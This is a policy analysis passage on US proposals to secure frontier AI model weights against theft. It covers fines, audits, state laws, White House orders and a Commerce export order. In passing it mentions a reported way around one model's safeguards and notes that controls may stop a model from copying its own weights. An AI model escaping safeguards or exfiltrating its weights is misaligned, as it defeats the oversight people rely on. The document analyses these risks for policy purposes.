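In general, the theft of a developer's weights would not itself be a violation. The Romney bill would have fined a developer for failing to implement CISA's standards, even if nothing had been stolen. A developer that implemented them all would have owed no fine if its weights were stolen anyway. CISA could have changed this by writing a standard that simply required companies to prevent theft, but agencies rarely write security rules that way.

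The July FRONTIER Act works similarly. A developer must follow its plan, so a theft would be a violation only if the developer had promised that none would occur. Failing to report the theft on time would be a separate violation. Section 1513 leaves the details to the department, whose contracts will probably also require practices rather than results.

This is the right approach for attacks by foreign states, because a company can do everything an expert would ask and still have its weights stolen. Fining the victim would also give it a strong reason to hide the theft. Even without such a fine, reporting a theft is risky for a company that has broken its own security plan, because officials may ask how the thief got in. The July bill doesn't bar them from using the answer in court. Congress could offer lower fines to companies that report quickly and cooperate, without excusing those that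 ignored basic precautions.

The alternative is to make developers pay for the harm that a stolen model causes, however careful they were. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms the part of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a general principle. Liability for stolen weights would avoid the need to agree on a checklist. But the victims might never learn which model the attacker used, and a big enough disaster could cost more than the developer is worth.

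### Does blocking a release help after a theft?

An emergency order under the July bill would do almost nothing about a stolen copy of the model, which the thief could keep running. An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind the thief. The bill extends orders to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but the orders still bind only those same parties.

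An order that held back the next model until the company fixed the vulnerability in its network could still prevent another theft. The Romney bill included only the power to halt release, which is less useful for this purpose than the power to halt development.

Blocking the release might even make things worse. If a hostile government stole an unreleased model that was very good at finding flaws in software, American banks and hospitals would want to use the same model to find and fix those flaws first. A ban on release would stop them. The July bill at least lets the Secretary write an order that allows particular users or purposes, so officials could give defenders access while still blocking everyone else.

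### The largest fine for 90 days

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, about the size of the leading companies in 2026, omits one required control for 90 days, such as a limit on how many employees can copy the weights. Under the Romney bill, the maximum fine would have been $1 million for each day, or $90 million. The maximum is the same under the July FRONTIER Act if the control is in the developer's plan and a court counts the omission as one violation.

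This penalty is 0.18 percent of the company's annual revenue, or roughly 16 hours of revenue at about $137 million a day. If the company left the control out for a year, the maximum penalty would be $365 million, or 0.73 percent of revenue. Defying an emergency order for 90 days could cost it $900 million, or 1.8 percent.

The same $90 million fine would be much harder for a smaller company to absorb. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue can count as "large" under the July bill if it spends enough on AI, and the fine would equal four and a half years of its revenue. A court would presumably take this into account, but the bill doesn't require it to.

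### Would companies spend more on security?

Companies would probably spend more on cheap controls. If background checks cost a $50 billion company $5 million a year, it would be silly to skip them and risk a fine of up to $365 million. Many of the measures at RAND's lower security levels are similarly cheap, and a careful company should be taking them anyway.

A company could, however, save money by leaving out an expensive control. Suppose that isolating the weights would cost $300 million a year, mostly because researchers would work more slowly. If the company thought it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, the expected fine for a year would be at most about $122 million. Courts and agencies also often settle for much less than the maximum, which would lower the expected fine further.

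Besides paying a fine, a company would be hurt by the theft and the bad publicity, and a court could order it to install the control once somebody noticed it was missing. These fines would therefore do more to stop a company from ignoring a problem after an audit than to make it spend heavily beforehand. But foreign spies may need only a few weeks to steal the weights, so the delay before the audit matters.

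Congress could make the fines large enough by tying them to revenue. The European Union's privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue for the most serious violations, which would be $2 billion for this company. Another good option is to take away whatever the company saved by breaking the rule and add a penalty. The Environmental Protection Agency tries to do this with polluters. This approach fits weight security well because the savings are usually easier to estimate than the harm from a theft.

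Higher fines under the FRONTIER Act would make sense only if the Act also set a firm minimum for what a plan must contain, because they would also increase the temptation to promise less in it.

### Can an auditor tell whether a state could get in?

An auditor can tell whether a company has a security control. It's fairly easy to count the people who can open the weights, look for forgotten copies, or check that moving a terabyte of data sets off an alarm. Testers can also try to break in. If a small team succeeds in two weeks, that is enough to conclude that the defenses are inadequate, even without a theory of how states hack.

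Passing a private auditor's test is weak evidence that a developer could keep its model weights from a leading intelligence service. Such a service may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, and it can spend two years getting an agent hired, which no private auditor can reproduce. Auditors also can't learn much from past thefts, because a state that has stolen a model has every reason to keep quiet. An auditor's certificate therefore wouldn't settle the dispute among RAND's experts about the upper security levels.

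Official approval has not always prevented breaches. In 2023, Chinese hackers read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email through Microsoft's cloud service, which had a federal security authorization. They used a stolen signing key to pose as legitimate users. The State Department, which was also hacked, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

The best available testers probably work for the government, since the NSA knows how foreign intelligence services operate. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than audits by a private industry built from scratch. The Institute was discussing AI evaluations, but its argument is even stronger for weight security, because private auditors can't use classified knowledge of current attacks unless the government clears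 them to see it.

Regulators should fine companies for missing controls, which auditors can verify, and use break-in tests to find what to fix next. If a failed test led straight to a fine, companies would look for lenient testers. A company that fails should get a deadline to fix the weakness and a retest by the same team, with fines only if it misses the deadline.

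## What would a federal mandate add to existing rules and incentives?

Fines and inspections are worthwhile only if companies would otherwise protect their weights too little. Whether a company would do so depends on how much a theft would harm it and on the rules it already faces. By December 2026, those rules included frontier AI laws in three states and several actions by the White House and the Commerce Department.

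### The case against a mandate

Developers already have a reason to guard their weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to rivals. Federal law also already punishes hacking and the theft of trade secrets, with up to 15 years in prison for stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centers.

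Security rules can also stay in place after the advice behind them has changed. In 2003 NIST advised organizations to make people change their passwords regularly. It dropped the advice in 2017 because it led people to choose weak, predictable passwords, but many workplaces kept the rule. A detailed federal rule on model weights could become outdated faster, because AI companies rebuild their systems often.

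A mandate would also burden new entrants more than large companies. An isolated network and overnight security staff cost roughly the same whether a company has one valuable model or ten, so a large company can spread the expense across more models than a start-up can.

Congress could address the last two objections by specifying which kinds of attackers a company must stop, letting the company choose its methods, and exempting firms that spend little on AI. The claim that companies already have enough reason to protect their weights is a more serious objection, because if it is true, a mandate is unnecessary.

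### Does the developer really lose the most?

A developer whose model is stolen still has its own copy and probably most of its customers. If a foreign intelligence service uses the stolen copy to break into hospitals, the developer may not lose any sales. A commercial rival could do the developer more damage, but it would risk a lawsuit if it sold the stolen model openly in the United States.

Suppose a security measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it an average of $120 million a year, so the company won't buy it. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, the measure reduces total losses by an average of about $1.3 billion a year, far more than it costs. These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but the company would make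 the same choice for a wide range of numbers.

Competition also discourages companies from adopting strict security, which slows researchers down. A company that adopts it alone may release its next model after its rivals. Every company might prefer that all of them adopt strict security and still not want to go first. A federal mandate would remove that disadvantage relative to American rivals, but not foreign ones.

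Developers' own policies suggest that competition affects their security decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do. These policies do not prove that any particular company has cut its security budget to keep up.

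### What do the companies promise?

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it can stop. In May 2025 it adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. The protections included more than 100 security controls, among them two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave, the measure RAND's experts disagreed about. Anthropic aimed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but did not claim to stop a state that targeted the company specifically. That same month it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its standard had to cover.

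Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends roughly RAND's SL2 security level for a model that could give major help with a biological or cyber attack, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, let alone foreign states. Google may exceed SL2 in practice, but the framework doesn't commit it to do so.

OpenAI's framework lists kinds of controls, such as access management and monitoring, rather than classes of attacker. For its most dangerous category, OpenAI promised to stop development until it had written an adequate security standard.

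The companies deserve credit for their candor about foreign states, and RAND thought the highest level was out of reach in 2024. But these are the companies' own statements, and there is little outside evidence. The estimate in the 2024 talk that most developers were at SL2 or SL3 roughly matches what they promised a year later, but it didn't come from an inspection and is now old. Congress would have learned much more from the GAO study in the June draft.

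### What have thieves actually taken?

Neither of the two leaks that RAND counted required a break-in at the developer, so better protection against break-ins there would not have prevented them. Meta had given its model to outside researchers before it spread online in 2023, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer.

Other known cases involve secrets, such as the documents Ding took, rather than weights. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign ties. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later.

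OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but nobody outside the company could check. That is a good reason to make companies report breaches to the government, although the July FRONTIER Act would not have required OpenAI to report this one because the hacker did not reach any weights.

None of these cases shows a foreign state copying a frontier model, as opponents of a mandate can fairly point out. That is weak evidence that no state has done so, since such a theft could easily stay hidden. Congress would have to act on a judgment about the risk, as it does with nuclear plants, rather than wait for a long list of thefts.

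### What do the state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish safety frameworks explaining how they protect their model weights. The July FRONTIER Act has much of the same structure but differs on several points that matter for weight theft.

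| | California | Illinois | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework due | January 2026 | January 2028 | One year after enactment |
| Weights covered | "Unreleased" | "Unreleased" | "Nonpublic" |
| When a theft is reportable | If it leads to death or injury | If it leads to death or injury | Always |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | From 2028 | Yes |
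| Government minimum for the framework | No | No | Yes, of uncertain strength |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

California's law, SB 53, was the first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires a company to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties." Because the law mentions internal parties, a company cannot leave its own employees out of the plan, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act.

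"Unreleased" is a worse word than "nonpublic." When a company starts selling access to a model over the internet, it has released the model but not the weights. The company could argue that the duty ends at that point, just when copies of the weights spread to the many servers that handle customers' requests. The better reading is that the weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes them, but the legislatures should have said so explicitly.

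The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but doesn't require a framework until January 1, 2028. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, gives the earlier date for security safeguards. For the first year, a large developer will mainly have to file a statement of who owns it, publish reports on new models and report serious incidents.

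Illinois adds an annual outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has one. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and must describe its internal controls in detail. As with the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, the auditor doesn't need security experience.

All three laws let a developer leave a theft of model weights unreported if it causes no death or injury. A developer would not have to tell the state, for example, that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it only to read diplomats' email. For stolen weights, this limit defeats the purpose of early reporting. California's legislators chose it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists, among the changes to the bill, restricting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause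 harm and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The state fines are also small. For a security hole that stays open for months, the federal June draft seems likely to be stricter than the state laws. A state court might well treat the hole as one violation and limit the fine to $1 million, while the federal fine would grow every day. FPF suggests that the draft might be more lenient, because it caps the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day and the state laws don't.

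### What has the White House done about weights?

President Trump's main order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up voluntary testing of models. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies would measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests, and the NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered." Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a license requirement.

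The order provides for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when companies share models with the government, but it doesn't require developers to protect the weights they keep. It states a policy of protecting American inventions from theft. Its most relevant directive requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a hacker who used AI to steal weights, but not one who stole them without it.

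The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary approach will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Companies may still feel pressure to show the government their models because, as Mondaq points out, refusing could bring unwelcome scrutiny. That pressure does not extend to securing the model weights.

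A presidential memorandum issued three days later does more for weight security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA, the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet personnel, stage joint test attacks, improve security at data centers and support security research that companies "cannot undertake alone."

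That is most of the practical help companies have lacked, and it required no new law. The weakness is that companies can decline, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* stresses. The memorandum also depends on existing funds and doesn't require the agencies to publicly disclose which companies have joined. A later president could cancel it as easily as the current president canceled the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

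### The export order to Anthropic

The government took its most forceful action the same month, but it did not last. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license for its Mythos and Fable models, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. The requirement also covered transfers to foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States.

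Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. On June 26 the department let about 100 trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely.

Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights, though Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a Biden administration rule had already tried to control some weights before the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025.

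An export control restricts who may lawfully receive a model, so it does little to stop theft. It might reduce the insider risk by keeping some foreign employees away from the weights, but citizenship is a crude indicator of loyalty, and AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. The department could perhaps do more by attaching security conditions to the licenses it grants. A company with many foreign staff and customers would find those conditions hard to avoid.

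The episode also shows that Washington has some power over developers without a new statute. But it used that power suddenly, on one company, over a problem with the model's safeguards rather than its storage, and stopped using it within three weeks. A company planning a security project that takes years would learn almost nothing from this about what the government wants.

### The auditors due by December 31

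On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

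The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

These auditors may not examine weight security at all. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House describes the controls as ensuring that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That description concerns a model's behavior rather than the theft of its weights. A control that stops a model from moving freely through a company's network may also stop it from copying its own weights, but an auditor could approve everything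 the White House describes without checking how many employees can open the weight files.

The companies could fix this themselves by adding weight security to the auditors' contracts, and they have until the end of January to include it in their internal standards. Their response will help test the claim that they don't need to be compelled.

### What could only Congress supply?

Agencies can already offer threat intelligence and personnel vetting without action from Congress. A statute could still give these programs steady funding, a legal basis that lasts beyond one presidency, and a guarantee that smaller developers can join. The fiscal 2027 intelligence bill would do part of this.

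A uniform minimum is a stronger reason to legislate. A state could set its own minimum, and a strict California rule would cover most of the leading companies. But state officials generally can't see the classified intelligence that shows how foreign spies work. Companies might also face a different list of controls in each state. The Defense Department can set a minimum only for its suppliers.

Federal experts can test a company's defenses only if the company invites them or a contract allows it, and the companies that most need a test may be the least likely to ask for one. Only a federal statute could authorize inspectors with security clearances to enter a company without its consent, and require the company to report every theft to the federal government, including those that have not yet hurt anyone.

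A statute would also be harder to undo. After Chinese hackers got deep into American phone networks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that an existing law obliged phone companies to secure their networks. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November and relied on the companies' voluntary promises instead. The commission could not have withdrawn a duty that Congress had written clearly into law, although an administration can always enforce a law weakly.

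The evidence for a mandate is stronger for ordinary protections, which inspectors can easily check, than for the most demanding ones. Nobody has shown that a legal requirement would keep out a leading intelligence service, or measured how much it would slow research. It would be sensible to require the ordinary protections now, and to have government teams test the more demanding ones at a few companies before requiring them of every company.

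Congress could also leave weights less protected than before if it replaced the state laws with something weaker. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 poses this danger, despite its good provisions on company security. The draft would override the three state laws, but it would let auditors certify themselves and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. If the security provisions became outdated, the states could not step in and Congress would have to pass another law.

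Illinois has a better way to avoid duplicate rules. Its law lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has judged at least as strict, including on outside audits. If every state did this, companies would have one set of rules, and Congress would have to match the states' protections before it could replace them.
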